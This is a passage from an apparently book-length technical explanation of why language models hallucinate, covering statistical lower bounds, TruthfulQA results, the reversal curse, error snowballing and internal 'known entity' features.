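The central step of the proof by Kalai and colleagues uses the fact that the training data carry no information about the birthdays they leave out. We can therefore treat those birthdays as if they were picked after training had finished. The labelling rule is fixed by then, so it can do no better on them than a coin toss. This makes its misclassification rate at least about half the missing mass, and multiplying by the factor of 2 in the earlier formula gives the whole missing mass.

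In the theorem, the model's errors come from facts missing from its training data, not from facts that appear there once. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that comes very close to the lower bound and remembers every answer it has seen, even once. For a person missing from its data, it abstains as often as people would and otherwise picks a date at random. All of its errors therefore concern missing people, and the facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many such people there are. A real network may also fail to retain a fact it met once, which would add to the errors.

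This construction also helps to explain why adding abstentions to the training text doesn't solve the problem. The model learns how often people say "I don't know" in reply to each question, but it needs to say so when it lacks the answer itself, even if those people have it. For example, someone's family may know their birthday and always state it, and a model that has never seen the date will imitate the family's confidence.

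### A million birthdays and a hundred million

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. This shorthand drops the correction terms, which can be large. The supplement gives the term for the size of the sample in a slightly more exact form, $6\ln(300N)/\sqrt N$. With 364 wrong dates per person and a singleton rate of 20%, the numbers are:

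| Birthday examples in training | Sample-size term | Lower bound on errors, before subtracting $\delta$ | Upper bound for the model they construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.7 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.4 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The error rates are shares of all replies, including abstentions. With a hundred million examples, the shorthand is nearly right. With a million, the theorem guarantees an error rate well under half the shorthand figure, and below about 320,000 it guarantees nothing. The constructed model would be wrong about 20% of the time in every case, but this is harder to prove with a small sample, so a lower guarantee doesn't mean that a model with less data hallucinates less. Any miscalibration lowers the guarantee further. A $\delta$ of 5 points would reduce it to 2.7% with a million examples and 13.0% with a hundred million.

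The earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala doesn't work for birthdays. It subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, and because each birthday has one true date and 364 false ones, that removes about 82 percentage points. The bound suits statements like the one about Alexa Wilkins's tuna sandwich, which have a practically unlimited number of false versions. If half of all such statements appeared only once, a calibrated model that generated them from scratch would be wrong about half the time.

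Collecting more text doesn't necessarily lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training data, which turns some repeated facts into singletons. The capitals of countries, by contrast, appear so often that their singleton rate is close to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't predict errors about capitals, and models rarely make them.

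### Films and invented biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relation by experiment in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, published in PNAS in February 2026. They turned film records into short statements of six items: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They set the share of facts that appeared only once by controlling how often each record was repeated. They then trained very simple models on 10,000 statements and had each model generate 10,000 of its own. These models choose each item based only on the one before it.

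The share of false statements rose almost in a straight line, from about 0% when no fact appeared only once to about 50% when every fact did. This supports the direction of the effect the theory predicts, but is only a loose test of its size. When every fact appears once, the lower bound on the error rate is 100% minus the miscalibration, so an error rate of 50% is possible only because these models were also badly calibrated. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, and they advise against treating the bound's coefficients as exact. Some of the errors must also come from the models' crude design. When a co-star appears in several films, such a model can begin with one true record and continue with details from another.

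In their other experiment, Miao and Kearns deliberately made calibration worse by giving extra weight to 312 of the training statements, about 6% of the total. In some cases the share of false statements halved. The effect was strongest where many facts appeared only once. Giving extra weight to every statement returned the error rate to its original level, because the proportions were then the same as before. Miao and Kearns think the extra weight makes a model repeat facts it has learned with confidence and produce fewer statements for which it can't tell true from false. However, the model may repeat the favoured facts too often.

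They repeated this with small neural networks and 10,000 invented biographies. In T5-small, a Google model, the hallucination rate fell by about 40% when 5% of the examples got ten times the weight in the last part of training. Accuracy on direct questions levelled off, whereas it would have kept improving without the extra weight. In two versions of GPT-2, the hallucination rate fell by only 8 to 10%, and only if the extra weight came early in training; adding it late made them worse. The smaller reduction is probably the better guide to today's chatbots, which are built much more like GPT-2 than like T5, though all of these models are tiny by current standards.

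Kalai and colleagues cite the study as largely corroborating their theory, but it isn't a fully independent check. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the reviewers named on the paper, "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech, match those two researchers' initials and employers.

### How far the idealisation matters

Real facts are seldom as arbitrary as the theorem assumes. A person's surname is a clue to their nationality, and their first name is a clue to the decade of their birth, so a model can often guess better than chance about someone it has never read about. This lowers the error rate for many kinds of fact, though hardly for the day and month of a birthday. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get facts that follow from rules wrong.

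The assumption that the test's errors are spread evenly matters more than it seems to. The threshold depends on how many wrong answers count as plausible, and when the theorem covers several questions at once, the one with the fewest wrong answers sets the threshold for all of them. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so adding one to a set of a million birthdays raises the correction term to at least 1 and makes the bound useless. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions, so this limits how we can combine questions more than it weakens the argument. Still, we shouldn't expect one number from this formula to apply to everything a chatbot is asked.

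The theorem also assumes that users ask about the same things, in the same proportions, as the training text discusses. Kalai and colleagues say that one may expect even more errors if this assumption fails. That seems right for someone who asks about an obscure relative, but wrong for the many people who ask about celebrities, whose birthdays the model has seen hundreds of times. The singleton rate therefore predicts how often users will see errors only to the extent that their questions resemble the training text.

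Invented citations are among the best-known hallucinations, and they are the hardest case for the theory. Academics advertise their work, so even an uncited article tends to appear on a personal page, in a CV and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore expected few titles to appear only once in the training data, and saw no statistical reason why a model must invent them.

Kalai and colleagues correctly reply that this doesn't contradict a lower bound, which allows any number of additional errors. They suggest that the errors arise because a network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same training data. Kalai and Vempala had already mentioned limited capacity, since the network's parameters have to hold much besides titles. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is part of the singleton argument. The theory explains well why a model invents a stranger's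 birthday, but much less about why it invents a book when the real one appeared many times in its training data. In such cases the lower bound is a weak test of the theory, because no amount of extra error can contradict it.

### What "inevitable" means

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much stronger claim, in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design, training method or data. They define a world by a function that gives exactly one correct output for every input. Under their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input.

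The proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists all the models, with every stage of training as a separate entry, and all possible questions. Suppose the correct answer to the first question is defined to differ from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question to differ from the second model's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong on at least one question. To make every model wrong infinitely often, the proof defines the correct answer to question $i$ so that it differs from the answers of all the first $i$ models. The fifth model is then wrong on the fifth question and every question after it.

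The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on facts such as birthdays. The "truth" in it is a function constructed so that every model on the list gets some output wrong, and there is no reason to think facts about people or history behave like that. Xu and colleagues infer that real models must hallucinate because the formal world is part of the real one. But the theorem implies only that any given model will fail at some conceivable task, which is also true of every other computer program. Abstaining doesn't help in their setting, because "I don't know" is wrong whenever the function gives a different output.

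*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes further. It argues that because the errors occur on infinitely many inputs, hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". This confuses how many questions a model gets wrong with how often it is wrong. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on. A model that fails on every question after the tenth fails on infinitely many questions, but it errs less than once in a thousand uses.

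Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this observation in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They show that, for any set of correct answers and any distribution of questions, enough good training data can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small. Their proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer in its training data and returns a blank for any other question. As the data grow, the program becomes less and less likely to be asked a question it has not seen.

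The proof relies on having seen all the short inputs, which can require an absurd amount of data. With 27 characters, there are more than $10^{28}$ strings of length 20. Suzuki and colleagues admit this, and they aren't recommending the program. They argue that if models hallucinate in practice, we should blame the data or the training method, not the diagonal argument, and they seem to be right about that.

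Suzuki and colleagues also mistakenly describe Kalai and Vempala's work as being about training data that differ from the real world. Kalai and Vempala draw the training data from the same distribution that the model is supposed to learn. The two results are compatible without any such difference, because the missing mass shrinks towards zero as the data grow without limit but can still be large for any amount of data that anyone has. Suzuki and colleagues also count the memorising program's blank as an error unless a blank happens to be acceptable. If a blank meant "I don't know" and counted as valid, the program would never hallucinate, even with very little data.

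### Saying many things or only true ones

A program like that is safe, but it never says anything new. Another group of theorists studies this tradeoff. In their setting, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024, a program receives valid examples from an unknown language, one after another, and no examples of errors. It has to produce new examples and must eventually stop making mistakes. Theorists have known since the 1960s that a program can't, in general, work out which language the examples come from. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still learn to produce only valid examples.

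Suppose the examples so far are 12, 24 and 36. The language might be the even numbers, the multiples of 3 or the multiples of 12. The number 48 is valid in all three cases, but 14 is valid only if the language is the even numbers. A cautious program outputs 48 and then 60, so if the language is the even numbers, the program misses most of them. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes the original method as repeatedly narrowing down to more restrictive sets, which eventually guarantees validity but may leave only a very small part of the language.

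*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between hallucination and mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few kinds of output. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, such work shows that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or miss some valid ones. The upweighting experiment with film records looks like a small practical case of the same trade-off, since those models made fewer errors by concentrating more of their output on a few facts.

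Results from 2026 suggest that the trade-off between validity and breadth is less rigid than it first appeared and depends heavily on how breadth is measured. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that if breadth is averaged along a fixed ordering of the language, a program can be eventually valid and still cover essentially everything. If breadth must also hold locally, there are collections of languages for which every eventually valid program leaves arbitrarily large gaps. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) adds the requirement that a program produce items promptly, and the conflict is then strong again. Allowing occasional hallucination makes breadth possible under this requirement, and a program can reduce the hallucination but not eliminate it.

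Hallucinating more doesn't always let a program cover more of a language, however. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs collections of languages that a program can cover to a certain extent while hallucinating at a certain rate. No program can cover these languages more fully by hallucinating more, or hallucinate less by covering them less fully. Together, these theorems show that never saying anything false and being able to say everything true are separate requirements, and that a program that meets one may be unable to meet the other. All of the theorems concern abstract sets of strings and long-run behavior, often for collections chosen to be difficult, and they don't predict how often a chatbot will be wrong.

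### Giving up calibration, or giving up guesses

Making a model badly calibrated isn't enough to prevent hallucination, even though Kalai and Vempala's lower bound shrinks as miscalibration grows. The model that always gives the same wrong date is badly calibrated and still hallucinates. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, identify innovation as what matters instead, and define it as the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data.

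If the training data are all true, any false statement a model produces must be outside the data. Conversely, most of the statements it produces from outside the data will be false if true statements are rare among possible ones and the data give no evidence about which unseen statements are true. Suppose that at most one unseen statement in 1,000 is true. Then, on average, no more than one in 1,000 of the unseen statements the model produces will be true, whichever ones those are. A model that puts 30% of its probability on unseen statements will therefore be wrong, on average, almost 30% of the time, whether or not it is calibrated.

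This settles a question that Kalai and Vempala had left open. Under their weaker assumptions, their bound faded as the training data grew, so a large enough corpus might still have eliminated hallucination. Das and Srivastava show that more data alone won't eliminate it in a model that keeps innovating. But their result assumes that unseen truths are indistinguishable from unseen falsehoods, and a model that has learned to multiply can correctly state a product it never saw in training. They also define a "fact" as any statement that can occur in the source of the data, so their theorem applies much better to everyday facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich, than to arithmetic or science.

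None of these results rules out a model that abstains when it has no grounds for an answer. Kalai and Vempala wrote that their bound "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". In a talk on the later work, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. That is logically possible, since a model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates. A useful model has to abstain selectively, and for arbitrary facts this looks more achievable than the theorems might suggest. They assume that a model can't tell which of 365 dates is a person's birthday, but leave open whether it can tell if it has seen that birthday before. Pretraining does little to train the model to act on that difference.

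## Copied mistakes, weak representations and errors that build on errors

A model invents a stranger's birthday because facts like this appear only once in the training text. But models also make mistakes about subjects that their training text covers many times. They repeat popular myths, miscount the letters in a word, and defend a wrong answer with claims that they reject when asked about them separately. These errors have different causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, more text about a subject helps a model that lacks a fact, but if that text repeats a myth, the model learns the myth better.

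### Questions that people get wrong

A model that fits its training text perfectly will name Sydney as Australia's capital as often as people do. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is probable in the training text. They contrast this with GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123. The right answer is 152,643, and people don't commonly write 14,812 instead. A model that predicts text better should therefore make fewer multiplication mistakes but repeat more myths.

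TruthfulQA tests this with 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies, that some people would answer falsely. The researchers tried the first batch on the largest GPT-3 model and removed the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. A reply counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was truthful but not informative. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

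Larger models were generally less truthful when Lin and her co-authors tested them. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The largest model in another family, GPT-Neo/J, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

The mirror example suggests that the small models may have avoided falsehoods by saying nothing useful. But the larger models also did worse at choosing between ready-made answers, where a vague reply wasn't possible. The filtering is also a concern because, as *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on a model called Gopher, points out, removing the questions GPT-3 got right naturally lowers its score. The same trend appeared, though, in other model families that hadn't been used to filter the questions.

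Lin and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether the models were copying mistakes or were confused by the wording. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models then did better than the smaller ones. They also paraphrased the original questions, and the scores hardly changed. If odd phrasing had caused the errors, the models should have made similar errors on the trivia questions and fewer on the paraphrases.

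The same checks can help to identify a copied mistake in a current model. The model should repeat the mistake when the question is reworded, and the mistake should be one that people make. The model should also tend to give the same wrong answer each time, whereas a model that is guessing a birthday may give a different date at each attempt.

### Larger models did worse, then better

The trend TruthfulQA first found, in which larger models were less truthful, has since reversed. OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web before answering, and *WebGPT* (2021) reports that the larger versions gave truthful and informative answers more often. By 2024, TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 81.2% with general capability among chat models and 69.7% among base models, according to *Safetywashing* (2024). *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the test's creators,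 says that the original trend no longer seems to hold even for base models, but it expresses less certainty about answers that models write freely.

These results are compatible with the idea of imitative falsehoods, but they show that better prediction doesn't always mean more copying. A larger model may be better at recognising what kind of writer would answer a question. In the Canberra example, recognising a reference work raised the probability of the right answer from 80% to 98%. Newer training text may also contain more articles that debunk these myths, or it may contain the test itself. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence of such contamination, which would make models look more truthful than they are.

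Post-training also affects scores. According to the creators' post, base models score well below chat models of similar general ability. But *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that training on example answers and then on human preferences lowered the tested models' multiple-choice accuracy by an average of 25%, though the paper elsewhere calls the decline slight. Truthfulness may improve when developers aim for it, but training models to give answers people like doesn't necessarily improve it.

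Models can still do worse than people on particular subjects. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared people and models on 28 statements about autism, some of them myths. The models were wrong 44.8% of the time and the people 36.2%. The most accurate model, GPT-4, was wrong 41.6% of the time, so the result may not apply to current models. About a fifth of the people had a close relationship with someone autistic, which may have helped them. A high error rate isn't enough to show that the models copied their mistakes, which could have other causes.

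### Passing the test without the question

Some of the apparent improvement could also come from flaws in the test. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. One weakness was that several wrong options often paraphrased each other, so the odd one out was likely to be right.

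The creators responded with a version that has only one right and one wrong answer to each question. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old one. The creators took this as a sign that the extra options had not helped models much in finding the right answer, and that past results were therefore probably valid. This seems like weak evidence. Guessing gets 50% with two options and only about 23% on the old version, so we would expect scores to rise even if some models had been exploiting the old format.

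The new version also has a weakness, because its true answers can often be identified without the question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple classifier only six features of each answer, including its length and the number of negations and hedges. It correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, but only 62.5% without the negation count. Negations are informative here because the true answer to a question about a myth is often that nothing happens. A model that favoured denials could therefore score above chance. The researchers then removed the pairs that contributed most to the problem. On the remaining 476 of the 790 pairs, the classifier barely beat chance.

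### Letters inside tokens

A model can also fail at a task that follows a simple rule, such as counting the letters in a word. The model receives a word like LADDER as one or more tokens, each represented by a number that doesn't indicate its spelling. To count the Ds, the model must have learned from other text which letters each token contains. Kalai and colleagues classify such miscounts as errors due to a poor model, because tokens are badly suited to the task.

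The 2025 preprint "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked in ten trials how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, spelled out the word before counting and got it right. The base model had therefore learned enough about spelling to solve the problem, but DeepSeek-V3 didn't use that knowledge when answering directly. A user can often get the same benefit by typing the word with spaces between the letters, which usually puts each letter in its own token. If this corrects the answer, the model wasn't missing the information.

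### A model that sees only two words

Kalai and his co-authors also give an example in which the model's design alone determines the error rate. Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the two words before it. Suppose half the prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of" and half are "He lost it and was completely out of". The correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind".

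Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model must treat them identically. If it gives "her mind" a probability of $q$, it gives "his mind" the remaining $1-q$. It is wrong with probability $1-q$ after the first prompt and $q$ after the second, so its average error rate is

$$\text{err}=\tfrac12(1-q)+\tfrac12 q=\tfrac12.$$

Changing $q$ or adding training text makes no difference, even if the text contains both sentences a million times without a mistake. To choose the right pronoun, the model has to use the word eight places back, "She" or "He". Models that use longer runs of words can include that word, but the data they need grow exponentially with the length of the run.

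The general version of this argument uses the recognition test from the previous section, in which a model's probabilities serve to separate valid replies from errors. Let $\text{opt}(\mathcal G)$ be the lowest misclassification rate that any model in a family $\mathcal G$ can achieve. If each prompt has exactly one valid reply and at least $C$ possible replies in total, then

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\left(1-\frac1C\right)\text{opt}(\mathcal G).$$

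For trigram models and the two sentences, $C=2$ and $\text{opt}(\mathcal G)=1/2$, which again gives an error rate of at least one half. Modern networks can take thousands of words into account, so they don't have this particular limit. Nobody knows $\text{opt}(\mathcal G)$ for a large network on most tasks, so the bound is more useful for thinking about these networks' errors than for predicting them.

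### References that don't exist

Unreliable storage may explain the invented references discussed in the previous section. A network stores articles in the same parameters as everything else it has learned and always produces probabilities for the next word, whereas a database keeps each article as a separate record and returns nothing when no record matches.

A language model can easily learn the format of a reference from many examples, but it has to learn the combination of author, title, journal and year separately for each article. A model that has only partly learned a reference can therefore attach a real researcher's name to a plausible title in a suitable journal. Even small weaknesses add up, because one wrong part makes the whole reference wrong. If each of five parts were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 59% of references would be entirely correct.

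Researchers have measured how many bits of information a network can store. One bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues used random data, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

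A birthday takes $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits, which would fill about four parameters at the higher rate for biographies and nine at the lower. If a reference takes 200 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 35 million references at 1 bit per parameter if it stored nothing else. A lack of space alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why large models invent references to well-known literature.

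The number of repetitions may matter more. An article that the training text mentions five times isn't a singleton, but five is far below the 100 exposures in the experiment. This would explain how invented references can be common even though few articles appear only once. The measurements come from artificial data, so the numbers may not hold exactly for real text.

### Facts that work in one direction

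The reversal curse is clearer evidence that a network can store a fact in a form that is hard to use. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" don't learn "B is A". The experiment, as described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), used facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Names and descriptions were paired at random, so the models could not have learned the pairs anywhere else. When a prompt gave the description first, the correct name was no more likely than a random one.

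The training objective explains this. Learning to predict the sentence about Daphne Barrington raises the probability of the film after her name, but doesn't require the model to raise the probability of her name after the film. The network computes the two probabilities from different inputs, and the loss on this sentence doesn't make them agree, even though Bayes' rule relates them. A person would see that the sentence answers both questions. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) likewise attributes the problem to one-way associations.

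Changing the training objective helps, which supports this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which predicts the next token, with GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in a text. On one reversal task, GLM got about 80% right, compared with 0% for Llama. A modified form of further training raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

Collecting more text is a less promising solution. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) say that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens because of Zipf's law, a pattern in which a few items are very common and most are rare. Many sources describe a famous person in both directions, but a rare fact may appear in only one. They instead train on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases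 in their normal order. Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation, and better on standard tasks than ordinary models trained on the same amount of data.

The reversal curse therefore results from how developers usually train models, and they have ways to reduce it. These experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and it is unclear how strongly the curse affects current assistants. Users are less likely to notice it now that assistants can search the web, because an assistant that finds "A is B" in a search has the sentence in its prompt and can work out the reverse. One sign of the curse is that a model can name the film when given the director but not the director when given the film, which means the fact was in its training text.

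### Defending a wrong answer

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from earlier tokens that people wrote. When it writes an answer, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A mistake can produce a context that is rare in the training text, where the model's next predictions are less reliable.

Patterns in the training text can make a second mistake more likely. People who write that a number isn't prime usually go on to give its real factors. A model that has wrongly answered "No" to "Is 9677 a prime number?" is therefore likely to give factors too, even though 9677 is prime. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is actually 9685. When asked separately whether 13 is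 a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said that it isn't.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set was about whether a number is prime, and every number was. The second was about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. Each question in the third listed 12 flights between cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was always impossible. Theory suggests that a network of this type can't solve large enough problems about primes or connections in a single step. But GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.40%, so both usually gave an answer before writing out any reasoning.

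ChatGPT answered 39.87% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%. Every question in a set had the same answer, so a model that tended to give the other answer would fail nearly all of them. GPT-4's lower score therefore doesn't show that it was the weaker model. In the more informative second stage, the researchers extracted the false claim from each wrong explanation and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognised 67.37% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87.03%.

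All the claims in the second stage were false, so a model that tended to say "No" would also have done well. That might explain the results on primes, where the models' original mistake was also to say "No". It explains the results on senators and flights less convincingly, because there the models had just wrongly said "Yes". At least in those cases, the first answer seems to have led the models to make claims they would otherwise have rejected.

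Asking about a claim on its own, in a new conversation, also distinguishes this kind of error from the others. A model that has learned a myth or lacks a fact should usually make the same mistake or another guess. If it rejects its earlier claim, the original context is a more likely cause. A similar effect can carry over from one reply to the next, as when models repeat their own false references in HalluHard, a test of longer conversations.

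The models made far fewer errors when told to think step by step before answering. They got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. Making the sampling more random had little effect. Mistakes in the step-by-step reasoning still led to further mistakes. In one answer about flights, ChatGPT counted three routes out of a city when there were two, then invented a third to match.

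### One error in a hundred tokens

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has used a simple calculation to argue that writing one token at a time is inherently unreliable. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the errors are independent, and the model can never recover from one. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

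$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n.$$

With $e=0.01$ and $n=100$, the probability of a correct answer is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With 1,000 tokens, it is about 0.004%. If the assumptions held, a model would need a very low error rate at each step to produce a long correct answer.

The assumption that a model can't recover does most of the work. Suppose instead that a model which has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $r$ at each later token. The probability that it is on track after $n$ tokens becomes

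$$P_n=\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n.$$

With $r=0$, this is LeCun's formula. With $e=0.01$ and $r=0.1$, it levels off at about 91% as the answer gets longer. A model can correct an error by checking a sum, running a program or writing "that was wrong". Correction matters most when only the final result counts, since a false claim in a published biography has still been published even if it is corrected later.

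The experiments with step-by-step prompts also show that longer answers can be more accurate, since the models wrote more tokens and made fewer mistakes. In the tests by McCoy and colleagues described earlier, OpenAI's o1 used far more tokens on the rarer kind of acronym and still got 99.9% right. Some tokens make later errors less likely because they record intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to produce in one step.

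Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that in long factual answers, an unsupported claim was more likely to follow another unsupported claim than a supported one. It was 1.08 times as likely in the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family and 1.71 times as likely in one with 8 billion parameters. In the larger model, an unsupported claim followed a supported one about 29% of the time, which implies a rate of about 50% after an unsupported one. The effect remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that contained both kinds of claim, so it doesn't simply reflect a mixture of easy and hard topics.

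For a given total number of errors, such clustering leaves more answers error-free than LeCun's calculation implies, because snowballing adds errors to answers that already have some. At the rates for the larger model, about 37% of claims would be unsupported in the long run. An answer with ten claims would then have about a 1% chance of containing no unsupported claims if errors were independent, and about a 3% chance with clustering.

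Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, because the relative rise in their error rate between the start and end of an answer was up to 39 times greater. On a test of writing biographies, the error rate of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters rose from 90.1% to about 95%, a relative increase of 5.8%. The error rate of the model with 32 billion parameters rose from 13.8% to about 45%, a relative increase of 229.6%. But the small model was wrong so often at the start that its error rate could not have risen much, and the large model was far more accurate throughout. Biographies may also begin with the best-known facts, which would make later claims harder to get right even if earlier errors had no effect on them.

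An intervention provides better evidence that errors cause further errors. Chakrabarti compared each model's probabilities with those of a stronger model and reduced the spread of the disagreement. Doing this only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21 to 60% of the second errors. Some of the benefit may have come from the stronger model's knowledge, since the method uses its probabilities to decide which tokens to discourage, but the experiment still shows that one false claim doesn't have to lead to another.

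A model's uncertainty provides little warning that this is happening. In the Qwen3 models, uncertainty about the next token jumped at the first unsupported claim but halved in less than one token, while the disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve.

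## How recall and invention differ inside the model

A model could avoid inventing a stranger's birthday if something in the network distinguished recalled facts from invented ones. Researchers have looked for such a signal in the numbers a network computes while it processes a question, and in how its answers vary when they repeat the question. Both have yielded useful signals, but these mostly track whether the model is recalling something rather than whether the answer is true.

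A network processes text in layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Given the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers collect information about Obama at the last token of his name. In the middle layers, a mechanism called attention carries that information to the end of the prompt, and the upper layers then pick out the city.

### How facts enter the network

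In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied how this machinery develops by training small models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer, and knowing one attribute did not help predict another. The researchers tested the models on new wordings, so memorising sentences did not help.

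The models first learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Their loss on the attributes then stayed for a long time at the level an ideal model would reach if it knew only these frequencies. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. The models began to connect names with attributes only after the plateau. The attention that carries information from the name developed during the plateau, and when the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

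Confident wrong answers about people outside the training data appeared at the same time as correct answers about people in it. Until then, the models had learned nothing about individuals and could only predict from overall frequencies, which is the best prediction for someone outside the training data. Learning about some people can therefore make a model worse at predicting facts about others. For example, if there are 100 equally common birthplaces, spreading the probability evenly gives a loss of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. Putting half the probability on one city without evidence, and spreading the rest over the other 99, gives an average loss of 5.2 nats.

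The models were still less confident about people absent from their training data than about people in it. The experiment may exaggerate the models' overconfidence because it trained them on a fixed set of people. Ordinary text keeps introducing new people, and pretraining penalises a model for predicting their details too confidently.

Within a few hundred steps of training on new people, the models lost much of what they had learned about the original population, while learning very little about the new one. Mixing in old biographies helped only partly. The attention patterns hardly changed, so Zucchet and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the feed-forward layers, which store the associations between names and attributes.

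### Features that mark a name as familiar

A hidden state mixes many kinds of information. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, separated them with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j d_j.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the fixed direction of feature $j$, and $a_j$ is how active that feature is at this token. Most of the $a_j$ are zero.

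The researchers asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the names in between. They then looked for features that, in all four categories, were active on one group and not on the other. One feature was active on Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

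To find out whether the model uses these features, they added a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d_j.$$

On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown" direction made the assistant version of the smaller Gemma model decline almost every time. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. These were very strong interventions, since the added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

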